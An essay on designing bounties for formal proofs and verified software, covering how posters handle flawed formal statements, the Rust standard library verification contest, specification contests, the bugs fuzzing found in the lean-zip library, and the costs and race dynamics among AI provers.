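OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs of all ten. A file published with the proofs lists twelve main theorems, their locations and their axioms, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) by the IT company noze. Someone who trusts the checker still has to read those twelve formal statements,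 but can skip the 249 pages.

Checking those statements includes checking the definitions they use. One of the results constructs a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. If the formal definition of "sofic" were slightly too strict, some familiar group might fail it, and the theorem would be true but uninteresting. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice such an error. When OpenAI published the proofs, the file listed their review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

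Finally, the poster can publish the statement some weeks before the bounty opens and invite corrections. Public statements that predate a proof have already been useful. In 2026 people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry. Formal proofs confirmed both using statements that were already in *Formal Conjectures*, so nobody could have tailored the statements to the proofs.

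This works best for famous problems. In the thread on standards that Rute started, Elliot Glazer thought that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library had already received thorough scrutiny. Timothy Chow considered it much harder to check that a formal theorem matches some lemma in a preprint. Few people would volunteer to study such a lemma, so whoever posts the bounty will probably have to pay a reviewer.

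### Who pays for a faulty statement

If a bounty pays automatically, the poster bears the cost of a loophole. This gives posters a good reason to check their statements, and provers know exactly what they have to prove. But automatic payment also rewards the loophole hunting that Carneiro warned about, since exploiting a loophole might take an hour and a real proof might take months.

If the poster can refuse to pay when the formal statement is wrong, the prover will have worked for nothing. A dishonest poster could read a valid proof, claim to have meant something else, and keep both the proof and the money. Provers who expect this will stay away or ask for much larger bounties.

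The sample from *Formal Conjectures* gives a rough idea of what automatic payment would cost. If three statements in a hundred are too weak and provers exploit all three, the poster of a $10,000 bounty should expect to lose $300. If the bounty also pays for a disproof, the expected loss could reach $700, depending on whether anyone can disprove the four unprovable statements. For a small bounty, paying according to the formal statement is probably cheaper than arguing about what it means.

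For a large bounty, the poster and prover could share the risk of a faulty formal statement by agreeing on a smaller reward for a proof that exposes one. The poster would publish an ordinary-language version beside the formal statement and name an independent arbiter. Once a proof passes, the poster would have 30 days to object, and any objection would have to include a corrected formal statement. The arbiter would then decide whether the proof exploited a difference between the original formal statement and the ordinary-language version. If it did, the prover would receive 10 percent of the bounty, and the other 90 percent would stay on offer for the corrected theorem. Otherwise, the prover would receive the full bounty.

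A poster could try to abuse this by demanding a trivial correction that breaks a good proof. Giving the original prover the exclusive right to claim the corrected bounty for a month would make that pointless, because the prover could adapt the proof and collect the rest. The arbiter would still have to stop posters from replacing the theorem with a harder one. For problem 124, an arbiter could have judged this only if the poster had said in advance which of Erdős's two versions the bounty was for.

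The reduced reward also gives people more reason to report loopholes during the correction period. Someone who finds a loophole before a $10,000 bounty opens may keep quiet and claim the money later. If they have an even chance of being first, waiting is worth $5,000 on average, so a small reward for reporting errors won't persuade them. If loopholes pay only $1,000 once the bounty opens, waiting is worth $500, and the poster can offer that much for an early report.

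Statements that are false by mistake need a different rule, because the prover can waste months on them and the poster's deposit may be stuck, as Bailey's was. The poster can offer the reduced reward for a proof of the negation and take back the rest of the deposit once someone claims that reward. The checker can handle this without an arbiter if the poster wants only a proof of the theorem. But for an open conjecture, a disproof may be what the poster hoped to buy, as with the Jacobian conjecture. An arbiter then has to decide whether the prover has refuted the conjecture or only found a mistake in its formal version.

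## Bounties for verified software

Verifying a program requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and somebody usually has to write it from scratch. *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, the rulebook of a contest to verify the Rust programming language's standard library, lists "lack of a specification" first among the difficulties. Most programs also have no literature to check a specification against, whereas someone who posts a bounty on the twin prime conjecture can compare the formal statement with a century of papers about it.

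Verified software consists of a program, a specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Whoever posts the bounty has to fix the specification in advance, because a prover who could choose it would choose something trivial. A company that already has a program can post it with a specification and pay only for the proof. If it needs a new program, it can post the specification alone, and the prover writes both the program and the proof.

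VerifyThis, an annual competition, leaves all three parts to the entrants. The organizers describe each problem in ordinary language and pseudocode, according to the French laboratory LMF (2026). Each of the 24 teams that entered in 2026 wrote its own specification, so a proof checker could not rank them and the organizers judged the results.

### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose a poster wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this:

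```
def Correct (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def sort : List Nat → List Nat := sorry
theorem sort_correct : Correct sort := sorry
```

`Correct` is the specification. A program `f` meets it if, for every list `l`, no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. The prover has to replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. Two lines are enough:

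```
def sort : List Nat → List Nat := fun _ => []
theorem sort_correct : Correct sort := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

This program returns an empty list for every input, and an empty list is always sorted. The kernel therefore accepts the proof, and the poster pays the bounty for a useless program.

The poster should also require the output to have the same elements as the input, but there is a wrong way to do this. If a number only has to appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input, a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Lean's library has a relation called `Perm`, which holds when one list is a rearrangement of another, repeats included:

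```
def Correct (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

Every list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so this specification fully determines the output. If the list instead contains customers to be sorted by age, two customers of the same age could come out in either order, and a poster who cares which comes first has to add a requirement.

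Even if its output is correct, the program may be too slow to be useful. A prover could submit one that tries every ordering of the list until it finds the right one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second could take 77 years.

Adding a condition on `f` cannot exclude this program. In Lean, two functions that return the same result for every input are equal, so anything one can prove about a fast sorting function is also true of the exhaustive search. To limit running time, the poster has to specify programs instead of functions, for example by defining a small programming language in Lean with an interpreter that counts the steps a program takes. The count must come from the poster's interpreter, because a program that reported its own running time could always report zero.

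Comparisons between two numbers are the easiest steps to count. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges them, needs at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 numbers. A limit of 20,000 would allow it and exclude any program that compares every number with every other, which takes 499,500. But a program could stay under the limit and still waste time on other work, so a careful poster counts all steps. A limit of 8,000 would make the bounty impossible to claim, because 1,000 numbers have so many possible orderings that any method based on comparisons sometimes needs at least 8,530.

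Memory needs a separate limit. Merge sort usually copies the numbers as it works, so sorting 8 GB of them can take another 8 GB of memory. Heapsort rearranges the numbers in place and sorts 1,000 of them with fewer than 18,000 comparisons.

| Requirements so far | A program that could collect the bounty |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns the empty list |
| It contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | Drops repeated numbers |
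| It is a rearrangement of the input | Tries every ordering |
| The program stays within a limit on steps | Merge sort |
| It uses almost no extra memory | Heapsort |

Each requirement also gives the prover more to prove, so the poster has to pay more. A poster who doesn't know how fast the program could be can hold a competition instead of setting a limit. Devcon's *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties* describes a workshop where Ethereum programmers competed to write a standard kind of token contract. The winner was the contract that cost least to run among those that provably met the specification.

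### The Rust standard library challenges

Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, but programmers can mark code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it themselves. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, reports that the library contains about 7,500 unsafe functions and 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. A mistake in any of them can cause undefined behaviour, such as reading memory the program has already released, after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program will do.

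In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Rust Foundation opened a contest to prove that the library is free of such behaviour. Each challenge names the functions to verify, the assumptions a prover may make, the criteria for success and usually a reward. Provers must use tools the organizers have approved and may not change what the library does. Their proofs must run automatically. A committee reviews submissions in the order they arrive, and at least two members must approve each one.

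Challenge 8, which resembles the sorting example, offers $10,000 for verifying the library's routines for sorting short slices (stretches of consecutive items in memory). The prover has to show that the routines never cause undefined behaviour, and write contracts showing that they "actually sort the slices". A contract consists of a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees.

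The program in this challenge already exists, so nobody can win by submitting one that returns an empty list. But the prover writes the contract, and a weak contract is easier to prove. For a sorting function, the postcondition might require the output to be in order but not to contain the same elements as the input, or the precondition might allow only slices of one item, which are always sorted. Under the rules, the committee therefore compares contracts with the library's documentation and watches for preconditions that exclude too many inputs. If the poster wrote the contracts in advance, a program could do this checking, but a library of this size would need thousands of contracts.

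Even a careful contract can miss a problem in unsafe code. For example, one Rust function takes a memory address and a length and returns a reference to a slice. If the address is misaligned, undefined behaviour begins as soon as the function creates the reference, so a postcondition, which applies only after the function has finished, comes too late to rule it out. Here the prover can require an aligned address in the precondition, but a longer function may calculate the address deep inside its own code.

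By October 2025 the committee had accepted solutions to nine of 27 challenges, as reported by Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)*. The rewards that had been set ranged from $5,000 to $25,000, depending on how hard the committee thought the work would be. These are some examples:

| Challenge | Reward | Progress by October 2025 |
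|---|---|---|
| Linked lists | $5,000 | Solved by Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven |
| Reinterpreting a value's bytes as another type | $10,000 | Solved by Le Blanc and Lam |
| Vector instructions | $20,000 | Solved by a team from the company Cryspen |
| Sorting short slices | $10,000 | Partial |
| Searching text for characters | $25,000 | No substantial work |

The 18 open challenges offered $220,000 in total. Fifteen, including both $25,000 challenges, had attracted no substantial work. Cook and colleagues counted at least 21 outside contributors, from only four institutions. They concluded that a contest needs tasks of varying difficulty, clear documentation and worked examples as well as prize money. Legal agreements with some institutions took months.

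The rewards do not match the depth of the proofs. The linked-list proof earned the smallest reward, yet it holds for lists of any length and covers some of the library's most intricate memory handling. Jacobs used VeriFast, a verifier from his own university, so he may have valued demonstrating it more than the $5,000. The contest has also paid for tools. The Rust Foundation's *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem* announced a cash prize for the team that connected another verifier, ESBMC, to the project.

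Cryspen's team earned its reward without proofs. The challenge required tested contracts for at least 100 vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The team wrote executable models of 565 and compared the models with the real instructions on random inputs, which exposed two bugs. A bounty that paid only for formal proofs would have excluded this work.

Contributors wrote 725 proof harnesses by hand for Kani, the contest's most popular tool, in about fifteen months. A proof harness is like a software test, but it calls a function with a symbol that represents every possible input. Kani then explores all the ways the function could run, up to a limit on how often each loop repeats, and reports a failure if a loop could exceed the limit. Around October 2025 the number of new contracts stopped growing. AWS then built Autoharness, which automatically wrote 16,748 harnesses, of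 which 11,970 passed.

That is more than a third of the library's roughly 34,000 functions, but most of these proofs establish less than the handwritten ones. Autoharness can work without contracts because it makes sense to check almost any function for undefined behaviour on every input. Across both methods, only 989 functions have proofs against a contract. Another 622 unsafe functions passed without one. Some may be safe however anyone calls them, while others may misbehave in ways Kani does not check, such as two threads changing the same data at once. Cook and colleagues treat these results as leads for further review.

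The contest has not found any previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability in the library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) takes this as a sign that existing testing works well. A company paying for bugs would therefore have got little for its money. The contest's sponsors bought assurance about every input and corrections to the library's safety comments and documentation. They have to take more on trust than the buyer of a Lean proof does, because none of the contest's verification tools has itself been proved correct.

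Software changes after the poster has paid. Rust publishes a new version every six weeks, so the organizers rerun the proofs whenever they update their copy of the library. VeriFast works on an annotated version of the code, and another program checks that this version still matches the original. A poster who wants a proof to remain useful should pay for maintenance separately or include a period of it in the bounty. The contest continues, and Michael Tautschnig of AWS was due to announce the winners of the latest challenges at RustConf in September 2026.

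### Paying for the specification

A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification captures what people want, but an organizer can test which faulty programs it excludes. Certora, a company that makes a verifier for smart contracts, has run contests on this principle with audit platforms, websites where security reviewers compete to find bugs. The organizer inserts a different bug into each of many copies of a program. Entrants earn money for every faulty copy that violates their specification, as long as the original program satisfies it. Without that condition, an entrant could submit `False`, which every program violates.

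The sorting example shows why this rewards complete specifications:

| Inserted bug | "In order" | "A rearrangement of the input" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Drops repeated numbers | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Never moves the last number | Caught | Missed | Caught |

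An entrant who thinks only about order earns half the money. To earn the rest, the entrant has to work out what else could go wrong, which is the work the poster wants to pay for.

The organizer has to keep the bugs secret until the deadline. Otherwise an entrant could write one narrow rule for each bug, such as "the output for [3, 1, 3] has three items", and catch them all with a specification that is useless for anything else. Secrecy helps less if the bugs come from a program that makes predictable changes, like deleting a line or replacing < with ≤, because entrants can prepare for those changes.

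A cleverer trick is to copy the original program into the specification and require every output to match the copy's. This catches any inserted bug that changes the output, and the entrant doesn't need to understand what the program is for. But the specification also copies any bugs in the original program. An organizer can discourage copying by having a person review the winning entries and offering a separate reward for any specification that exposes a real bug in the original.

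Splitting the reward for a bug equally among everyone who catches it can also create a loophole. If two entrants catch the same bug, each gets half, but one who has secretly entered twice gets two-thirds. Some inserted bugs are harmless. For example, replacing ≤ with < in a merge sort doesn't change the result for a list of numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable, so no correct specification can catch the change. The organizer should remove these bugs before scoring.

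Even an honest score reflects only the bugs somebody thought to insert. Hirai, who ran Proof Market, described a bug as the difference between what happens and what people think should happen, and pointed out that these expectations are "not accessible, until people are surprised".

The Devcon workshop tried to produce such surprises with a "reverse bug bounty". Participants looked for flaws in a specification by writing faulty programs that satisfied it, whereas an ordinary bug bounty pays people to find faults in a program. The program that returns the empty list would have won against the first specification for sorting. A poster could run a contest like this in the weeks before the main bounty opens, although someone would have to judge whether each program was faulty.

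### Hirai's wallet

Hirai wrote a wallet, a smart contract that holds money for its owner, and proved in Isabelle that it met a specification. In February 2017 he tested it by putting 1,000 ether into it and inviting anyone to take the money.

The specification had two main theorems. If anyone other than the owner calls the wallet, it stops without sending anything. If the owner calls it, it sends the owner the whole balance. Both theorems allow for the program running out of gas, the computing budget that the caller pays for in advance.

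To win, an attacker had to take the money from the wallet on the real Ethereum network, so the bounty tested parts of the system that no proof checker examines. Hirai's proof was about his own formal model of Ethereum's virtual machine. If the real machine handled some instruction differently, the wallet might not behave as he had proved. By September 2017 he had checked the model against 40,617 of Ethereum's standard test cases, skipping 24 because they involved several calls. The specification also identified the owner by an address, so anyone who stole the owner's secret key could have emptied the wallet without violating either theorem.

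In the September 2017 slides *Specifying the Ethereum Virtual Machine for Theorem Provers*, Hirai described the bounty as "since closed" but did not say whether anyone had taken the money, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against verified contracts. The reward would certainly have interested attackers, since 1,000 ether was worth about £250,000 at the exchange rate implied by another figure in the slides. But Hirai had introduced the project with a slide titled "Don't trust it", and the wallet was a very simple program that he had meant to follow with more complicated ones.

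### What the proofs of lean-zip left out

lean-zip is a library for compressing and decompressing files, written in Lean. Kim Morrison produced it with the AI coding agent Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems has roughly this form, for any data smaller than a gigabyte:

```
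decompress (compress data) = .ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could not establish this for every input. As the only requirement in a bounty, though, the theorem would be too weak, because a prover could satisfy it with two functions that return their input unchanged. The poster would then have paid for a library that doesn't compress anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker would send it a file made some other way. lean-zip's other proofs cover several parts of the compression format.

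Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the July kernel bug in Lean, had Claude search the library for bugs over a weekend in April. He described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found two bugs.

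One was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each file inside, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking whether the archive was large enough to contain the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens untrusted files. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

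The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory, 24 of them for bookkeeping. It stored this total in 64 bits, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the total wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could read far more data into them, overwriting other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

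Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Researchers got a similar result in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They found bugs in the part the proof did not cover and none in the optimizations it did cover.

A bounty for the round-trip theorem would have paid in full despite both bugs. A better specification could have prevented the crash, for example by requiring that the archive reader never request more data than the archive contains. That requirement would also have kept the archive reader from triggering the runtime bug, which Claude reached through another archive with a false file size. But the bug would have remained in the runtime, where other programs could trigger it, because every proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime is correct. A poster who plans to use the software should therefore keep some money for ordinary security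 testing.

### What verified software costs

Verifying a large program used to take years. The proof for seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system), took roughly 20 person-years. According to Hirai, CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Coq. At 1,800 hours a year and $100 an hour, 20 person-years would cost $3.6 million. The largest reward in the Rust contest would pay for 250 hours at the same hourly rate.

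AI systems have made parts of this work much cheaper. Even if Morrison had supervised Claude full-time, lean-zip would have taken only two months of one person's work. It is much simpler than a compiler or an operating system, so the figures don't show how much cheaper seL4 would be today.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach of the company Runtime Verification describe in more detail what AI can take over. They checked eight pieces of cryptographic code, mostly written in Rust for systems that prove a computation ran correctly. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and people write a specification for it. People and AI systems then prove that the code meets the specification, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

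The team stated six theorems about a function that decides how far to shrink the data in each round of a calculation. Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved two of them, and the team merged the proofs on consecutive days in February 2026. In May the other four still contained `sorry`. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two theorems are a small sample, but they saw the same pattern in informal experiments: AI provers dealt well with routine case distinctions and simple arithmetic, while people still designed the specifications and found the loop invariants, the conditions that must stay true each time a loop repeats. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph solves 99.4 percent of PutnamBench, but there the formal statements are already written.

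One of Aleph's two theorems shows how easily a specification can cover less than its description. The plain-language description is that a round never shrinks the data past its final size, but the formal theorem applies only when no further input is due to join the calculation in a later round. The function seems to handle the other case correctly too, but a bounty on the formal theorem would have paid for a proof of only the first.

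The translation from Rust can also leave a gap between the original code and the code that is verified. The tools could not handle some of the original code, so the team rewrote its mathematical core in a simpler form and verified that version. They consider the two versions equivalent, but Lean did not check this. Other researchers have reported cases of Hax, one of the translation tools, producing Lean code that behaved differently from the Rust. Someone who posts a bounty on Rust code should therefore translate it first and publish the Lean version with the specification, so that provers cannot choose a translation that makes the proof easier.

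Larger projects will give a better idea of current costs. The Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot aims to verify the software behind the Signal messaging app in Lean from end to end, and Klaus and colleagues plan to take part. Runtime Verification has also worked on Linux kernel code that reads descriptions of video devices. That code had two serious memory errors, reported sixteen years apart. The company's method is to rewrite the code in safe Rust, show that the new version behaves like the old one, and prove that it is free of this kind of error. This kind of work would suit a bounty well, because the old program supplies most of the specification. The poster would only have to decide what the new version should do with inputs that the old one mishandled.

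Cook and colleagues tried using language models to turn programmers' safety comments into formal contracts for the Rust library. They call the work preliminary, have not measured how often the contracts are right, and require a person to review each one before adding it to the library.

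## Setting the price and running the race between provers

Whoever posts a bounty has to set a price before anyone knows what the proof will cost. For AI provers, the most detailed public figures come from PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems. In *Aleph Prover* (2026), Logical Intelligence reports that its AI system had solved all 672 by August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem. The costs it reports range from 9 cents to $1,469, about twenty times the average.

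The company kept the average down by raising its spending limit only for problems that remained unsolved. It first allowed $100 per problem, then $300, then $1,000, and solved the last few with another $500 each. The average includes failed attempts, but it leaves out whatever the company spent on 28 problems before correcting their formal statements, which Aleph had found to be wrong. A prover working for a bounty would have had to bear that cost.

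Prices fall quickly. In November, *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of 670 of the 672 problems at an average of 17 cents per problem, failures included. The system ran on a research supercomputer, so this figure is an estimate of what the developer of its language model would have charged at off-peak rates. One other system had reported the same average, and the others that solved at least 99 percent averaged between $3.52 and Aleph's $74. The systems count their costs differently, and a model may have seen some of the solutions in training, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, a poster who took Aleph's average as the going rate in August could have been offering hundreds of times too much by November.

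Open research problems cost far more, mainly because most attempts fail. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test of 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. The other 66 attempts, each with a limit of $300, produced nothing, and nobody knew beforehand which two would succeed. Counting the failures, each resolution cost about $10,000. A $300 bounty would have covered either success but not the failures, so no sensible prover would have started work for it.

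Many published prices leave out the cost of failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, and *OEIS Open* (2026) puts the average cost of a resolved one at $10. Each attempt had a limit of $50. If every failed attempt reached that limit, the cost per resolved conjecture, including failures, was about $127. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions for its ten results of August 2026 took about $2,000 of computing, but gave no figure for problems its model had failed to solve.

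The length of a proof is also a poor guide to price, even if the poster could guess it. Reservoir's *Clawristotle* describes two formalizations of known research-level theorems by AI agents under human direction. One is 10,445 lines long and cost about $6,300 in AI model fees, while the other is half as long and cost about $15,000. Neither cost includes the time of the people who chose the definitions and checked the final statements.

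Someone posting a bounty can at least work out the most a proof is worth. In the thread Khoriaty started in 2024, Kim Morrison asked how much computing people would be willing to buy to get a theorem proved. Bolton Bailey thought this was easier to answer for software than for mathematics. A bug puts a known sum of money at risk, and a proof that a compiler optimization is safe saves a measurable number of processor cycles.

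### Thirteen provers for one proof

A price that is too high also causes trouble, because it attracts too many provers. Suppose n provers race for a bounty B. Each spends c on one attempt and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first valid proof wins everything, and the provers are equally fast. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and each prover has an equal share of that chance, so each can expect a profit of

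B(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n − c.

Take a bounty of $1,000 and an even chance of success, and use Aleph's average of $74 as the cost of an attempt:

| Provers | Chance of a proof | Total spent | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $74 | $426 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $222 | $218 |
| 6 | 98.4% | $444 | $90 |
| 13 | 99.99% | $962 | $3 |
| 14 | 99.99% | $1,036 | −$3 |

Up to thirteen provers can enter without losing money on average. If thirteen enter, they spend a total of $962 on a proof that one of them could have found for $74.

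Some of that duplication is useful. If the theorem is worth $1,000 to the poster, the second attempt adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a proof, which is worth $250, and the third attempt's contribution is worth $125. The fourth adds $62.50, less than it costs. Three attempts therefore make sense, but the other ten provers together spend $740 to increase the chance of a proof by an amount worth $125.

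If the provers tried one after another and stopped at the first success, they would need two attempts on average, costing $148. Aleph took about six hours per proof on average, so two attempts in a row would take about twelve hours. Racing would save the poster only about six hours and cost the provers an extra $814.

Cheaper proofs don't reduce this waste, because provers keep joining until their combined costs nearly equal the bounty. At 17 cents an attempt, 5,882 provers could enter the same race and together spend almost exactly $1,000. The poster can limit the waste only by offering less. If an attempt costs $74, a bounty between $148 and $197 attracts exactly one prover, but the same bounty attracts nobody if an attempt really costs $150.

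Posters who don't know p and c can start the bounty low and raise it, as Logical Intelligence did with its budgets. A prover who finishes early might hold the proof back for a higher price. But if the bounty stands at $200 and rises by $10 a day, waiting another day pays only if the chance that someone else claims it first is below about 5 percent. Competition therefore keeps such delays short, except for theorems that only one prover can handle.

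The model assumes that provers care only about the bounty. In September 2026 OpenAI heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, and set an internal AI model on all those still open. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and does not intend to claim the prize. Nobody who wanted only the $1 million should have entered at that cost. A famous theorem can attract this much effort for the publicity alone, so a bounty on one may change very little, while money matters more for an obscure lemma.

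### When the provers are copies of one model

Thirteen independent provers would almost certainly find the proof, but companies that all rent the same AI model are not independent, because a problem that defeats one may defeat them all. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail, and each company's expected profit becomes pB/n − c. Six companies would then enter the $1,000 race and spend $444 in total, and the poster would still have only an even chance of getting a proof.

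Repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra suggest that real copies come fairly close to this. After their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom let the model try many of the conjectures again:

| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Erdős problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Erdős problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Erdős problem 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Erdős problem 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

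Overall, 7 percent of these attempts succeeded, but success depended mostly on the problem. If every attempt had had an independent 7 percent chance, ten successes out of ten on problems 74 and 126 would have been practically impossible. The attempts differed in budget and settings, so this was not a controlled experiment, but extra copies seem to have been worth paying for only on the three problems with intermediate success rates. Together, these attempts and the main test cost over $220,000.

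A prover who doesn't know what kind of problem a bounty covers can learn a lot from other people's failures. After five failed attempts with the same model, a sixth is probably a waste of money. But provers in a race have no reason to announce their failures, so each may pay to find out the same thing.

Copies can also share faults unrelated to mathematics. *h1* (2026) reports that sixteen runs of one proving system on Erdős problem 125 all ended when the program that runs Lean took too long to respond. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses the same language model, had already resolved the problem.

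A poster is therefore better off with a variety of systems than with many copies of the best one. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) argues for an open Lean challenge in which people bring their own AI agents, on the grounds that no setup is best for every part of an open problem and many independent ones make faster progress than any one team. OpenAI tried to get the same variety from a single model by asking some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove the opposite, and by encouraging the groups to try different approaches.

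A race rewards variety. Suppose six identical copies of a system have entered for the $1,000, with an even chance that they all succeed or all fail. A seventh copy could expect only $71 before costs, since it would split every win with the other six. An unrelated system with the same even chance could expect $286, because half the time it would have no competition. Even an unrelated system with a 20 percent chance could expect $114 and should enter. This is an advantage of an open bounty over hiring whichever prover has the best record.

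### Exclusive periods, deposits and auctions

The simplest way to prevent duplicated work is to let one prover at a time claim the bounty. Under the same assumptions, that prover spends $74 and can expect a profit of $426. If the attempt fails, someone else can claim the bounty. This saves the provers hundreds of dollars, but the poster still pays $1,000 for work that should cost $148, and the excess goes to whichever prover succeeds.

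Bailey's proposal to auction the exclusive right would return that difference to the poster. If several provers can each expect $426 from the right, they will bid it up to about that much. On average the poster sells the right twice before someone succeeds, collects $852 and pays out $1,000. The net cost is $148, which is the cost of two attempts. The poster doesn't need to know p or c to run the auction.

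Selling the right to the wrong bidder delays the poster much less when the bidders are AI provers. Aleph's slowest PutnamBench proof took 69.5 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's longest successful attempt on the Erdős conjectures took 84 hours. An exclusive period of a few days would be enough for many theorems, so a failed attempt would delay the poster by only that long.

Real bidders differ, however, and the highest bidder may just be the most overconfident. Bidders also risk the price of the right on top of the cost of the attempt, which favours large companies. Mac Malone pointed out in Khoriaty's thread that buyers of design work often pay several designers a small fee for samples before choosing one. The poster of a large bounty could similarly ask bidders to prove an easier lemma first.

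A deposit is meant to stop people from reserving a theorem and then doing nothing. *On Ethereum Prover Market Design* (maryam and mike, 2025) analyses deposits in a related market, where the producer of a block on the Ethereum blockchain buys a cryptographic proof that the block's transactions are valid. The paper compares two schemes. In the first, a lottery, anyone may deliver a proof, and the prize goes to a randomly chosen prover among those who did. In the second, the buyer assigns the job to one or more provers, who lose a deposit if they don't deliver.

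Let V be the proof's value to the buyer divided by its production cost. In their model, the lottery costs the buyer about ln V times the production cost, and deposits work better once each is larger than V/ln V times that cost. If V is 1,000, the lottery needs a prize of about 7 times the production cost, and a deposit works better only if it exceeds about 145 times that cost. For a proof that costs $74 to produce, that is a deposit of about $10,700.

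This result doesn't carry over directly to theorems. Any prover in that market can produce the proof at a known cost, so a prover who doesn't deliver has chosen not to, but someone who reserves a hard theorem may work honestly and still fail. If failure costs the prover a deposit D, the expected profit is pB − (1 − p)D − c. For the $1,000 bounty, a prover with an even chance of success can accept a deposit of up to $852, but one with a 10 percent chance can accept only $29. Large deposits therefore drive provers away from the hardest theorems, which already have the most trouble attracting them. It would be better to charge provers for the time they keep a theorem reserved and refund the rest of the deposit if they give up early.

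### Agent Hunt

In February 2026 four AI agents competed under rules of this kind for bounties in simulated money. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) describes how they tried to formalize about 200 pages on algebraic topology from a textbook by James Munkres. The agents wrote their proofs for Megalodon, a proof checker based on set theory. The researchers took the idea of bounties from Flyspeck and hoped that a market would divide the work more flexibly than a central plan.

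First, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 spent about eight hours writing 230 formal definitions and the formal statements of 393 theorems, without proofs. For each theorem, it estimated the length of a textbook proof, the difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the cost of formalizing it at $100 an hour. These estimates became the bounties, which totalled 45,000 simulated dollars, or tokens. After that, nobody was allowed to change the statements, so that an agent couldn't make a theorem easier before proving it.

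The four competing agents were called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave. Two used OpenAI's Codex and two used Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent could lock a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10 percent of its bounty, and could hold at most ten locks. If another agent proved a locked theorem, the bounty still went to the holder of the lock. Agents could also break a theorem into lemmas and put bounties on those.

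The formalization grew by about 102,000 lines in 63 hours. The agents used roughly a week's allowance on three $200-a-month AI subscriptions, worth about $150. They specialized without anyone assigning them topics. Bob, for example, did much of the work on covering spaces, and Dave concentrated on abstract group theory.

The agents made little use of their own market. They placed 709 tokens in bounties whose creator Brown and colleagues could identify, a tiny sum next to the original 45,000:

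| What happened to the bounty | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The agent that posted it collected it | 279 |
| Another agent collected it | 114 |
| It was still open at the end | 312 |
| An agent removed or rewrote it | 4 |

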